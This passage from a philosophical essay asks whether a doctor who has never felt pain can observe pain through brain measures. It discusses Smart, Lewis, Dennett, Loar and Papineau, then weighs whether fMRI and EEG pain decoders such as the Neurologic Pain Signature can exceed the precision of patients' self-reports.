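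Pain has more typical effects than that belief does, though someone who wants to look brave may hide them. The word "apt" also covers the paralysed patient in the hospital, whose state may be of a kind that makes people cry out even though the paralysis prevents it.

### Smart on lightning and the evening star

Even if Georgiev is right about some observers, and they use "pain" only as shorthand for brain activity, the word can still refer to the pain on J. J. C. Smart's identity theory. In his 1959 article, available as extracts in MIT's *J.J.C. Smart, "Sensations and brain processes"* (2015), Smart argues that a sensation is a brain process in the strict sense in which lightning is an electrical discharge. The flash and the discharge are the same thing.

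This is not a claim about what words mean. Aristotle could talk about his aches even though he believed that the brain cools the body. Smart imagined a nation of late risers who knew the evening star but had never heard of the morning star. When they spoke of the evening star, they were referring to the planet other people called the morning star.

The same applies in reverse to a doctor who knows the neural description but not the feeling. The doctor's shorthand must stand for the activity in the patient's brain, because nobody thinks the recording on the screen is a pain. If the pain is that activity, the doctor has been talking about pain all along, just as a blind electrician can talk about lightning. The doctor still does not know how the pain feels to the patient.

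Smart considered the objection that even if a sensation is a brain process, people must recognise it by some special mental quality. He answered that reports of sensations are "topic-neutral", meaning they leave open what kind of thing they are about. "I see an orange after-image" means roughly that something is going on that is like what goes on when the speaker really sees an orange. Likewise, a person who has never heard of doctors can report a doctor's presence by saying "someone is in the room". Smart (2006) still thought the identity theory needed this idea to avoid accepting nonphysical properties.

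A translation of "I am in pain" along these lines might be "something is going on in me like what goes on when a pin sticks into me". This works for most people, but a doctor who feels no pain from pins would have to talk about what goes on in other people. Smart also admitted that his answer works only if people can notice that two things are alike without being able to say how. He was unsure about this, and called the objection the strongest he had to deal with. A critic will reply that people can say how the two are alike, because they both hurt.

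Smart and Lewis gave different reasons for accepting the identity. Smart thought that no experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism, on which pain is a by-product of the brain that affects nothing. He compared this to the choice between geology and Philip Gosse's theory that God created the Earth about 4000 BC, complete with fossils, which no evidence can refute. Smart preferred the identity theory because it is simpler and avoids peculiar laws connecting billions of neurons to a single sensation. A doctor who infers pain from brain activity therefore relies on simplicity if she follows Smart and on a definition if she follows Lewis.

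### Mount Fuji and the map

In 2025, Georgiev also accepted that a neural description can refer to pain. He compared the experience to Mount Fuji and the description to a map, which captures some of the mountain's properties even though it is not the mountain.

This is hard to reconcile with Georgiev's 2020 dilemma, which treated "shorthand notation for the observed brain electric impulses" as one of two ways of failing to understand "pain". If a neural description refers to the pain, so does shorthand for that description. He can still say that the observer doesn't know what the pain is like, just as a map can show where Mount Fuji is without showing the view. But he can no longer argue that using the word as shorthand means the observer has failed to observe the pain.

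Georgiev also calls the activation of neurons "what the pain experience looks like to external observers". People who see what a mountain looks like have observed the mountain. He would answer that observers obtain only the results of measurements, not the quantum state he identifies with the experience, but people who look at a mountain don't obtain its quantum state either.

### Does the brain produce something extra?

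Georgiev rejects functionalism, which he defines as the view that a brain made of insentient particles produces conscious experiences. He argues that, in classical physics, these experiences could not affect anything, because the brain's initial state and the laws of motion fix everything it will do. Calculating the brain's future movements would give the same result whether or not one assumed that it produces experiences.

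The argument works against a view that treats experience as an extra product, but Armstrong and Lewis deny that there is such a product. For them, pain is the brain state that makes people wince, so it has effects. Georgiev's second calculation would leave out the pain but keep the state that fills its role in humans. On their view this is impossible because the pain is that state, just as a storm is moving air and water.

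His definition is also unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a particular type of mental state is its role in a system, not what it is made of. Functionalists can disagree about whether the word "pain" names the role or the state that fills it. Smart thought functionalism and his own theory differed little about what exists, because most functionalists would readily accept that purely physical brain states underlie the functional ones.

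Georgiev calls the opposing view, that the mind and the brain are the same thing, reductionism. Lewis and Smart are reductionists in this sense. But Georgiev's reductionists also hold that the brain's particles are sentient. Lewis and Smart didn't need to say this, because a whole can have a property that its parts lack, as a sharp knife is made of atoms that aren't sharp.

Georgiev could reply that anyone who knows how the knife's atoms are arranged can see why it cuts, but nobody can see why a certain arrangement of neurons should hurt. Lewis would answer that hurting just is filling the pain role, so neuroscience can explain why a state hurts by explaining how it fills that role. Whether that explains enough again depends on Lewis's definition.

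### Vegemite, and what Mary gains

Lewis thought his view could be right even if Mary did not know what red is like before she left her room. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he accepted that no lesson in physics or physiology could teach anyone what Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, tastes like. But following Laurence Nemirow's 1979 dissertation, he proposed that people who taste it gain abilities rather than information. They can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

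Lewis illustrated this with a machine that stores information and reasons with it. It can also make a template of any pattern it encounters and use the template to recognise the pattern later. If the machine has never encountered a particular pattern, it may have a complete description of the pattern but no template. When someone shows it the pattern, it gains the ability to recognise the pattern but no new information. Lewis suggested that people might be rather like this machine.

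If so, a doctor who has never felt pain lacks an ability but can know every fact about the patient's state. This doctor could not imagine the patient's hip pain, and might be slower than a colleague to guess that the patient dreads being turned over. But the doctor would fully understand the statement "the patient is in pain".

Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, described the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising an experience. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, argues that nearly everyone who writes about this view takes it to deny that knowing what an experience is like involves knowing any facts. Lewis did write that knowing what an experience is like is not the possession of any kind of information, but he explained in the postscript that he meant such knowledge does not eliminate any possibilities that were open before. That leaves room for other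 senses in which Mary learns something.

*Knowing What It Is Like* describes a more general tension behind the dispute, between two plausible ideas. The first is that a person must have had an experience to know what it is like. The second is that knowing what it is like requires knowing an *answer* to the question of what it is like. The ability hypothesis easily explains the first idea but has more trouble with the second, because an ability is not obviously an answer to a question.

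Critics have also looked for cases in which someone has the knowledge without the abilities. Someone with no visual imagination who is staring at a ripe tomato seems to know what seeing red is like, even if they cannot picture the color a minute later. People can also see finer differences between shades than they can remember, so a person may know what an exact shade looks like while seeing it but fail to pick it out the next day.

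Jackson had a different objection, based on the lecture about other minds that makes Mary doubt whether other people's experiences of red are like hers. She keeps her abilities while she doubts, so her doubt is not about them. Lewis could say that she is wondering whether the same state fills the same role in other people. But her complete physical knowledge would have let her settle that before she left the room, and her question seems new. This objection matters more than the others for the hospital case, because the doctor's conclusion is also about someone else.

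### RoboMary

Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he imagined that her captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She notices the trick at once, because she already knows what effects blue and yellow things would have on her nervous system, including the thoughts they would cause. Dennett believed that people expect her to be surprised because they imagine someone who knows a great deal, when she is supposed to know every physical fact.

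Dennett later described RoboMary, a robot who has black-and-white cameras, although her type normally has colour vision. She knows everything about how her type processes colour. In the simplest version, she looks up the colours of things and writes a program that adds them to her camera images. This looks like cheating, because she has given herself the experience, so he added a version in which she cannot put her colour system into any of the states that go with seeing colours. Instead, she builds a model of herself, works out how seeing a ripe tomato would affect the rest of the model, and adjusts the rest of her own system to match. When she finally gets colour cameras, nothing surprises her.

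If this works, a creature could know what an experience is like without having had it, and Georgiev's fourth step would be false. But RoboMary doesn't reach this knowledge by reasoning alone. She works out which changes to make to herself and then makes them, which no human doctor can do with their own neurons. A surgeon who gave a doctor the lasting effects of a toothache would not have helped the doctor to *deduce* what toothache is like. Lewis had already written that "counterfeit traces" of an experience could also teach someone what it is like. RoboMary makes her own counterfeit traces, so her case fits the ability hypothesis at least as well as it fits Dennett's stronger claim.

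### Reports as data about how things seem

Dennett also proposed a method for studying experience from the outside, which he called heterophenomenology. The researcher records a subject's vocal sounds and other behavior, interprets the sounds as statements, and uses them to describe how the world seems to the subject. The researcher does not assume that the statements are true. Similarly, a reader can describe the London of a Sherlock Holmes story without believing that Holmes lived there.

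Someone who has lost a leg may say that their foot is burning. The foot is gone, so the report is not reliable evidence about its condition, but it is good evidence that the person seems to feel burning in a foot. Researchers can look in the nervous system for whatever explains this.

Dennett's method does not require the researcher to be acquainted with the subject's experience or to have felt anything similar. Critics object that it records only people's beliefs about their experiences and leaves out the experiences themselves. Dennett replied that any experiences people have without believing they have them are as inaccessible to them as to anyone else, and that if people believe in experiences they do not have, researchers have to explain those beliefs.

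Dennett's answer is weaker for pain than for some other experiences. A person can misjudge how much of a page they see clearly. But an amputee whose missing foot seems to be burning really is in pain, so a description of how things seem to the amputee already includes the pain. The researcher can then accept the report of pain as true, which goes beyond the neutrality Dennett requires.

Dennett himself went further and denied that there are private qualities to explain. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, compares this with saying that the sun only seems to go round the Earth. Rapaport disagrees with Dennett and insists that he, at least, has such qualities, but he doubts that argument will persuade many people on either side.

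### Physicalists who think acquaintance matters

A physicalist does not have to choose between Lewis and Georgiev. Brian Loar, in *Phenomenal States* (1990), and David Papineau, in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), held that people form concepts of experiences, called phenomenal concepts, by having or recalling those experiences, and that these concepts pick out physical properties.

Loar compared phenomenal concepts to a traveller's ability to recognise an unfamiliar desert plant. The traveller has no name for the plant and knows nothing about its biology, but can think "there's another one of those". Someone who has been in pain can likewise think "that feeling again". Papineau proposed that a phenomenal concept uses the experience itself, or a faint copy of it, much as quotation marks display the word they are about. This would explain why nobody can acquire the concept from a book.

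On this view, Mary acquires a new way of thinking about something she already knew. Before her release, she knew that people who look at tomatoes are in a certain brain state. Afterwards, she knows that they have *this* experience. Both thoughts are about the same fact. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, treat this reply as one version of a wider physicalist strategy that uses phenomenal concepts to answer several arguments.

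Acquaintance therefore gives people a direct way of thinking about pain, but it does not reveal everything about what pain is. Lewis's account of experience also needs this limit. Stoljar says in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* that the account depends on rejecting the "identification thesis", roughly the claim that people who have an experience thereby know exactly what its felt quality is. If that thesis were true and pain were a pattern of neural activity, anyone in pain should be able to tell that it was.

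It is not obvious how similar an experience must be to supply the concept. Mandik points out in *The Neurophilosophy of Subjectivity* that few philosophers would expect Mary to be surprised by a new shade of grey or a 17-sided figure. So the most anyone can plausibly require is that a person has had a *relevantly similar* experience.

Like Nagel, Mandik separates forming a belief about what an experience is like from being justified in holding it. The theory of phenomenal concepts says that people need the experience to form the belief. Mandik doubts the theory, although he notes that both physicalists and their opponents hold it. People can learn their height by sight or, if they are blind, in some other way, and he sees no good reason in neuroscience to think that concepts of experience are different. He describes one attempt to find such a reason, which proposes that seeing red changes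 both Mary's colour-processing cortex and the frontal or associative regions that let her remember and imagine red.

In another objection, Chalmers argues that phenomenal concepts either have a physical explanation or do not. If they have one, people can imagine a creature with the same concepts and no experiences, so the concepts do not account for what Mary learns. If they have none, physicalists have only replaced unexplained experiences with unexplained concepts. A physicalist can reply that such a creature is impossible even if people can imagine it, because the experience is part of the physical state. That reply is consistent, but it assumes that pain is identical to a brain state and gives no new reason to believe it.

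### A billion people with radios

Block argued that a system could fill all the roles in a functionalist theory and feel nothing. He imagined that the government of China gives each of a billion people a two-way radio and simple rules for responding to signals. Together, they control an artificial body for an hour, passing signals among themselves so that the whole system has the same organisation as a human mind. If a pin went into the body's arm, the system would enter a state that filled the pain role, but Block doubted that the system would feel any pain. If he was right, pain cannot simply be whatever fills the role. Philosophers call this the problem of absent qualia.

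Inverted qualia raise a related problem. Schlick thought it meaningless to suggest that two people who agree about every colour might experience those colours differently. Those who find the suggestion meaningful take it to show that two people could have states with the same role but different felt qualities.

Colours suit this example because swapping red and green would change few of their relations to other things. Pain is harder to invert, because it is hard to imagine a state that feels like pleasant warmth but makes people scream, beg for morphine and dread its return.

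Sydney Shoemaker answered Block in *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975). Part of the role of pain is to make people believe that they are in pain. If a state without feeling could fill that whole role, it would produce the same belief, so the feeling would make no difference to what people believed about themselves. Nobody could then know that even their own pains had a feeling. Since people do know this, Shoemaker concluded that absent qualia are impossible. Block replied that the feeling could still produce the belief in humans, even if something else produces it in an imitation.

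Shoemaker accepted that inverted qualia are possible. He held that functionalists can define what it is for experiences to be alike or different in quality, but not each particular quality. Rapaport makes room for qualia by analogy with numbers. Different sets can serve as the number 3 if each occupies the right place in a sequence. Similarly, different physical states might serve as "red" in different people.

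A brain scan might distinguish two patients who act alike but have different neural states in the same role. It would not show whether either patient could feel the difference. Block's argument about the radio system threatens the definition of pain more than the diagnosis. It gives the doctor little reason to doubt that this patient can feel pain, since the patient's brain is made of the same materials as the brains of people who say that they hurt.

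### The madman and the Martian

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis tried to allow for two imaginary cases of pain. A madman feels pain as other people do, but his results from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to avoid it. A Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but his body works by hydraulics. When someone pinches him, many small cavities in his feet fill with fluid.

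Lewis thought that both the madman and the Martian were in pain. To cover both, he defined pain relative to a population. A creature is in pain if it is in the state that fills the pain role for the appropriate population. The madman is in the physical state that fills that role in ordinary humans, and the Martian is in the one that fills it in Martians. Lewis's criteria for choosing the population can conflict. It should preferably be ours, include the creature, be one in which the creature is not exceptional, and be a natural kind such as a species.

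On this view, the silent patient can be in pain even if the patient's state has lost its usual effects, as long as that state fills the pain role in humans generally. But if N does something quite different in people with severe brain injuries, it is unclear whether the doctor should compare the patient with all humans or only with people who have such injuries. Lewis's criteria do not clearly settle this, and it seems strange that whether the patient is in pain should depend on which group the doctor chooses.

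Lewis denied that his theory left out how pain feels. "Pain is a feeling," he wrote, and he held that a theory of what makes a state pain is automatically a theory of what it is like. He thought that only someone with independent reasons for believing that roles and physical states are irrelevant to pain could say they are irrelevant to how it feels. The patient's case gives some reason to doubt this, at least for the part of the theory that mentions populations. If different other people existed, what is normal for the group could change while the patient's body stayed the same, and it is hard to believe that this could change how the patient's hip feels.

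### Which kind of prior knowledge each view requires

Georgiev claims that the inference presupposes knowing what pain is like. This could be a claim about how the link between pain and brain activity is discovered, what justifies applying that link to someone else, or what "pain" means. Lewis, Armstrong, Smart, Dennett, Loar and Papineau can all accept a weak version of the claim about discovery, which is that somebody must have felt pain, though not necessarily the researcher or the doctor.

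None of these philosophers has to accept the claim about justification. Lewis's doctor relies on a definition and a scan, and Smart's doctor relies on the simplest theory that fits the evidence. A doctor who follows Loar and Papineau uses their own past pain to form the concept of "that feeling", but applies it to the patient because the patient's brain is in the relevant state.

These philosophers disagree about whether someone must have felt pain to understand the word. Lewis and Armstrong define pain by what it does, so a doctor who has never felt it can fully understand "pain", although on Lewis's view the doctor will lack some abilities. This doctor can also understand the word through Smart's topic-neutral translations, if "me" is changed to "other people". Dennett would add that a doctor with complete physical knowledge could work out what pain is like. Loar and Papineau accept the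 requirement in a limited form. On their view, the doctor can use "pain" correctly and refer to the right state, but needs to have had a similar experience to think of it as the patient does. They could therefore grant Georgiev that a doctor without this experience doesn't fully understand the result, and still say that the doctor has observed the pain.

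## Whether a pain measure built on self-report can go beyond it

A functionalist doctor who has never felt pain still needs to know which brain state has the role of pain in humans. Researchers find this out mostly by scanning people and asking them to rate how much it hurts. These ratings are imprecise, because two people can give the same number to different pains and one person's ratings of the same pain can vary. A pain decoder trained on such ratings may never be more accurate than they are, in which case a doctor could never have good grounds for believing a scan over a patient.

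### How a decoder learns from ratings

Wager, Atlas and colleagues built the Neurologic Pain Signature, probably the best-known pain decoder, in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013). They started by scanning 20 healthy volunteers with fMRI while heating each person's left forearm for ten seconds at a time. After each heating, the volunteer rated the pain. The researchers had chosen four temperatures for each person based on that person's earlier ratings. The lowest averaged 41°C and felt warm but not painful, while the other three averaged about 43, 45 and 47°C and hurt.

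A computer program then worked out how to predict the ratings from the scans. It divided the brain regions that earlier studies had linked to pain into tiny cubes, called voxels, and gave each voxel a weight. The decoder multiplies the activity in each voxel by its weight and adds up the results:

signature response = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here *a*₁ is the activity in the first voxel, *w*₁ is its weight, and *n* is the number of voxels. Activity raises the estimate of pain in voxels with positive weights and lowers it in those with negative weights. To test whether the formula would work on someone new, the researchers left out one volunteer at a time, calculated the weights from the other 19, and predicted the missing person's ratings. On average, the predictions were off by just under one point on a nine-point scale.

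To give a yes-or-no answer, the decoder also needs a threshold. The researchers set it at 1.40 for telling pain from warmth, so any higher response counted as pain. Sensitivity is the percentage of painful cases that the decoder classifies as pain, and specificity is the percentage of painless cases that it classifies as painless. In an easier test, the forced choice, the decoder compares two scans of the same person and picks the one taken during greater pain.

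Wager and colleagues tried the decoder on three further groups, bringing the total to 114 people. The table gives the main results as percentages.

| Participants | Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Painful heat and warmth | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 33 | Painful heat and warmth, different scanner | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| 40 | Painful heat and warmth | 85 | 78 | 93 |
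| 40 | Painful heat and a photograph of an ex-partner | 85 | 73 | 95 |
| 21 | Painful heat and warmth, before a painkiller | 90 | 81 | 90 |

The result for the second group slightly overstates the decoder's accuracy, because the researchers had to reset the threshold to suit the new scanner. Everyone in the third group had recently been through a painful break-up. Looking at a picture of the ex-partner activated many of the same brain regions as heat did, and the decoder classified the response as physical pain about a quarter of the time. The researchers gave the fourth group remifentanil, a strong opioid, sometimes telling them so and sometimes telling them they were getting no drug. At the highest dose, the signature response fell by 53 per cent, whether or not people knew they were getting the drug.

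A specificity of 73 per cent would produce many false positives in a hospital. Suppose doctors scanned 1,000 distressed patients who could not speak, and 100 of them were in pain. If the figures for the photographs carried over, the decoder would correctly identify 85 of those 100 but also classify 243 of the other 900 as being in pain. Only about a quarter of its positive results would be right. The forced choice is more accurate, but it needs two scans of the same patient, perhaps before and after a painkiller, and shows only during which scan the patient was in more pain.

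Wager and colleagues tested the signature only on healthy people and one kind of pain, and they did not present it as ready for clinical use. They warned that such a decoder could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain. This warning applies to patients with severe brain injuries.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied the signature to 18 studies of 15 people each. Six studies involved pain, and the rest involved unpleasant emotions or demanding mental tasks. The signature detected 73 per cent of the pain cases (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out pain in 92 per cent of the others (its specificity). *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* found that people who reported more pain than others did not show correspondingly more brain activation, and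 an analysis with the signature gave the same result. A decoder may therefore be good at ranking one person's pains but poor at comparing different people's. Alternatively, people may use the rating scale so differently that their ratings, rather than the decoder, are misleading.

### Newer decoders and their labels

Many recent decoders use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and doesn't need a large scanner. They still learn from labelled examples, so the meaning of a decoder's result depends on what the labels represent. This makes it hard to say which decoder is best, since 80 per cent accuracy at telling strong heat from weak heat isn't equivalent to 80 per cent accuracy at predicting pain ratings.

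*PainDECOG* (2025) used electrodes inside the brains of hospital patients, who rated their pain from 0 to 10 during their stay. In the simplest version of the task, the researchers labelled scores above 3 "pain" and scores of 3 or below "no pain". A patient who gives a 3 is reporting some pain, so a "no pain" result from this decoder doesn't rule out mild pain.

*EEG-Based Acute Pain Classification* (2025) used no ratings and labelled each recording by the strength of the stimulus. One reason was that attention, anxiety and the wish to make a good impression can lead a person to rate identical stimuli very differently. Another was that people report pain only after thinking about the stimulus, whereas a stimulus label matches the exact moment the stimulus arrives. But attention and anxiety can also change how much a stimulus hurts, so labelling by strength removes some real variation in pain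 along with some of the reporting error.

*Bridging the Gap in Pain Measurement with a Brain-Based Index* used EEG outside the laboratory to test an index on people's everyday pain. It drew on 155 recordings from 48 people, but about 110 of the recordings came from just three people. Only eight people in the study had no pain, which is a small sample for learning what the absence of pain looks like.

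### The argument for a ceiling

Overgaard and Sandberg (2021), in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, doubt that any objective measure of experience can be more precise than people's reports. (Morten Overgaard, a consciousness researcher, is not the philosopher who wrote about Jack and the pentagon.) They ask how anyone could know that a measure is about experience. Researchers think that working memory has more to do with consciousness than the appendix does, but only because of what people notice and report about their own minds. Patterns of brain activity are linked to experience in the same way. They conclude that a measure validated by its agreement with reports "cannot have any higher precision than the introspective observation/report".

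Applied to pain, the argument has three steps:

1. Researchers can find out that a brain pattern goes with pain only by comparing it with what people report.
2. Such a comparison cannot show that the pattern is more precise than the reports.
3. So nobody can know that a pain decoder is more precise than the reports behind it.

Chalmers's point that bridging principles have to come before any experiment supports the first step. If he is right, researchers have to assume something like "people who sincerely say they hurt usually do", and cannot learn it from their data. But his point doesn't establish the second step, because researchers can need an assumption to get started without it limiting how precise their results eventually become.

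Overgaard and Sandberg work on improving reports and do not claim that they are always accurate. In the experiment behind their scale, people glimpsed simple shapes and invented their own categories for how clearly they had seen them. Some started with six categories but revised them because they could not tell where one ended and the next began. Everyone finished with four, from "no experience" to "clear experience". Before careful instruction, many people say they saw nothing when they had a vague feeling of something being there. A later reply to critics, *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, denies that the scale was ever supposed to be immune to differences in where people draw the lines between categories.

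Pain ratings presumably have the same problem, since people can disagree about when an unpleasant pressure starts to count as pain. So both sides accept that reports contain errors, but they disagree about whether a brain measure could ever detect one.

### What averaging can fix

The second step fails for one kind of error. Suppose a person's rating on a given occasion is

*r* = *p* + *b* + *e*

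where *p* is how much it really hurts, *b* is an error that everyone makes in the same direction, and *e* is a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the random errors typically amount to 2 points, the average of 100 independent ratings of the same pain will typically be off by only 0.2 points, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of ratings. A decoder benefits in a similar way, since its weights have to fit many ratings at once. If the brain activity reflects the pain closely enough, the decoder's estimate can be nearer to *p* than the rating the person gave on that occasion. A student can likewise learn to spell better than any of their teachers, provided the teachers make different mistakes.

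The shared error *b* does not shrink. If everyone rates their pain two points too low, the decoder will learn to do the same. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, similarly contrasts pressing the wrong button, which averages out over many trials, with the effect of a question's wording, which does not.

Jung, Jun and An (2026), in *EEG-Based Pain Classification via Sample Selection to Mitigate Subjective Label Bias*, built a decoder that accounts for unreliable ratings. They recorded EEG from 41 people who touched warm surfaces, cool surfaces, or a "thermal grill", whose alternating warm and cool bars produce a burning feeling although neither temperature hurts by itself. *Toward a More Empathic Measure of Pain* explains that the system trains two models side by side on the same recordings. An example counts for less if the brain activity strongly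 conflicts with the rating. If the models' predictions differ, the example may lie near the boundary between two levels of pain, and so be useful for training. The system gradually drops examples that seem unreliable or uninformative. It sorted pain into three, six or ten levels significantly better than comparable decoders, and it also worked on kinds of thermal stimulation that were not in its training data.

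A decoder trained on pain ratings learns what a "7" looks like in the brain only from other ratings of 7, so when it appears to correct a person's rating, many reports are in effect overriding one. This helps if the person pressed the wrong key, but it does harm if the rating was right and the person's brain is unusual, and the decoder can't distinguish the two cases. If the decoder is tested against ratings, a better score means that it predicts ratings better. That is good evidence that it has learned something about pain, but it cannot by itself establish that the decoder is more accurate than the ratings.

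### Pauen and the thermometer

To remove errors that everyone's self-reports share, researchers need information from another source. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, argues that they can get it, as physicists did when measuring temperature. He draws on the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang's account of how thermometers, first checked against people's sense of warmth, came to correct it. If the second step of the ceiling argument were valid in general, nobody could have made a thermometer more precise than that sense.

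Pauen identifies three strategies that helped scientists get past this point. One is to improve the instrument by removing a known source of error. For example, a thermometer's glass expands when it gets hot, which distorts the reading. To correct for this, a scientist can measure the glass's expansion between a very low and a very high temperature and calculate the values in between. Even a crude thermometer is good enough for this, because the two temperatures are so far apart.

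Another strategy is to test the instrument on something whose value the scientist already knows and can change. If a scale shows one kilogram, it should show two when the scientist adds another kilogram. The last strategy is to improve these standards. Until 1948 the standard for brightness was a candle made of whale wax, which burned unevenly. Scientists could look for whatever made the flame vary, control it, and eventually switch to a better source of light.

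Pauen thinks all three strategies are available for pain. For example, the Neurologic Pain Signature did not account for expectation or how much control people felt they had, although both affect how much pain they report. In 2017, Woo and colleagues developed a second decoder for what the signature had missed, and the two together predicted pain better. Woo and colleagues still relied on ratings, but Pauen points out that they could have used only very strong expectations, whose effects anyone would notice. A decoder trained on these might pick up weaker effects that people fail to report, much as the crude thermometer was used to correct a finer one.

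Standards for pain have to be indirect, because a pain can't be stored as a reference sample. Researchers can instead apply heat of a known temperature, which usually causes pain of roughly known strength. Physicists have used indirect standards too, such as when they defined the unit of electric current by how much silver it deposited.

Pauen's most persuasive example is about vision. If a person's left eye is shown red stripes moving one way and the right eye is shown green stripes moving the other way, the person sees only one set at a time, and the two keep swapping. Researchers usually ask people to press a button at each swap. Frässle and colleagues tracked eye movements instead, because the eyes follow whichever stripes the person is seeing. To compare the two methods, they showed both eyes the same stripes and switched them at chosen times, so they knew when the experience should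 have changed. The eye movements recorded these changes more accurately than the button presses did.

Here an objective measure did better than self-report, and researchers could tell that it did. They only had to assume that people see a change when the picture in front of both eyes changes, which nobody seriously doubts. The corresponding assumption about pain is riskier, because although a hotter stimulus usually hurts more, how much more depends on the person, the situation and what they felt a moment before.

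### Six temperatures and three words

Pauen offers a thought experiment to show that a decoder could also make finer distinctions than people do. Suppose researchers use stimuli at six temperatures. People can describe the resulting pain only as weak, medium or strong, while the decoder sorts it into six levels that match the temperatures. The invented numbers below show how people might describe each stimulus in 100 trials. The average counts weak as 1, medium as 2 and strong as 3.

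| Stimulus | Decoder | Weak | Medium | Strong | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| ii | 2 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| iii | 3 | 25 | 70 | 5 | 1.80 |
| iv | 4 | 5 | 70 | 25 | 2.20 |
| v | 5 | 0 | 35 | 65 | 2.65 |
| vi | 6 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 2.90 |

No single report distinguishes stimulus i from stimulus ii, since most people call both weak. But the average report rises with every step, because people call stimulus ii medium more often than they do stimulus i. Pauen concludes that we would have very strong reason to think the decoder distinguishes six degrees of felt pain, not just six temperatures.

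Another explanation fits the numbers equally well and gives the same averages. Perhaps people can feel only three degrees of pain in this range, and stimulus ii causes medium pain on 35 of 100 occasions and weak pain on the other 65. A decoder that returned a 2 on all 100 occasions would then be measuring the heat and missing real differences in how much the stimulus hurt.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by keeping the temperature fixed. If the decoder measures pain, its estimate should be higher when people say "medium" than when they say "weak". Wager and colleagues did this kind of analysis on their second group. After they controlled for temperature, the signature response still predicted how much pain people reported, although less strongly. That is better evidence for Pauen's view than the thought experiment, but it still relies on comparing the decoder with reports.

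### The citalopram study

Pauen's last example is a real experiment. Ma and colleagues (2016) gave people citalopram, an antidepressant that can also relieve pain, and measured its effect on heat pain with both ratings and the Neurologic Pain Signature. Both measures fell, but only the fall in the signature was statistically significant. Pauen takes this as a sign that the signature may be slightly more sensitive to pain than self-report is.

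This evidence is weak. Two results can fall just on either side of the conventional threshold for significance without differing meaningfully. To show that the signature was more sensitive, the researchers would have to compare the two effects directly. Even a clear difference would not show what the signature was more sensitive to. The drug might dampen some response in the brain to heat without making the heat hurt less, in which case the nearly unchanged ratings would be accurate. Pauen says he uses such studies only to illustrate that a method could work, and this one is adequate for that purpose.

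### Felt pain or the response to harm

The same doubt applies to pain decoders generally. Nociception, the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli, can happen without pain. A decoder might measure nociception, or only the brain's reaction to something sudden and attention-grabbing. Since harmful stimuli usually hurt, its results would still agree with people's ratings most of the time.

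There is good evidence that brain activity during pain is less specific to pain than it looks. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* points out that equally striking but painless touches and sounds produce very similar responses in EEG and fMRI. Even electrodes placed in the insula, a region many researchers associate with pain, record similar signals for painful and painless stimuli. Some fast brain rhythms may be more specific to pain.

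For *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals* (2016), Salomons and colleagues scanned two people who had never been able to feel pain because of a rare genetic mutation, and four people who could, while applying stimuli that would normally hurt. The "pain matrix", the group of brain regions that usually responds to painful stimuli, became active in both groups, so inferring pain from that activity would have been a mistake for the two people who felt none.

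This is a serious problem for the simplest bridge principle, on which activity in certain regions means pain, but less so for the signature, which depends on the pattern of activity within those regions. Wager and colleagues found that the pattern inside a region could usually distinguish heat from the photographs of ex-partners, even when both activated that region. Salomons and colleagues also had only two participants who could not feel pain. Even so, their study suggests a good test for any pain decoder, which is to try it on such people and see whether it wrongly detects pain.

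*Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* defends the signature by noting that it followed people's pain more closely than it followed the heat, in both strength and timing. The response was stronger when the same stimulus hurt more, so the signature does not measure only skin temperature. This does not entirely rule out that it measures nociception, because the signals that reach the brain can also vary while the temperature stays the same, and opioids weaken those signals as well as the pain. The paper's main finding is that harmful input and people's efforts to control their pain act through separate brain systems, which suggests that the signature captures one contribution to pain and misses another. Woo and colleagues' second decoder also supports this interpretation.

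The thermal grill separates felt pain from harm more cleanly, because it causes a burning pain without any harmful temperature. If a decoder's estimates rise and fall with people's ratings on the grill, anyone who thinks the decoder tracks the brain's response to harm, rather than felt pain, has to explain what harm the brain is responding to. They could reply that the grill also tricks the nociceptive system, which is probably true. But the more closely this supposed response to harm matches felt pain, even in illusions, the less reason there is to think that they are two different things.

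### Infants

Newborn babies cannot rate their pain or describe it later. In *New Method Can Sense Babies' Pain*, Mika reports that researchers at Oxford recorded EEG from 72 infants and found a characteristic pattern of brain activity less than a second after a painful event. The researchers hoped this finding would lead to a better way of monitoring pain in infants.

None of the infants could confirm that the event hurt, so the researchers could not use self-report to distinguish pain from nociception, even in a sample of infants. They could establish that the pattern follows procedures that hurt adults and check whether it also follows harmless touches or loud noises. To conclude that the pattern indicates pain, they have to assume that the infant brain resembles the adult brain in the relevant respects.

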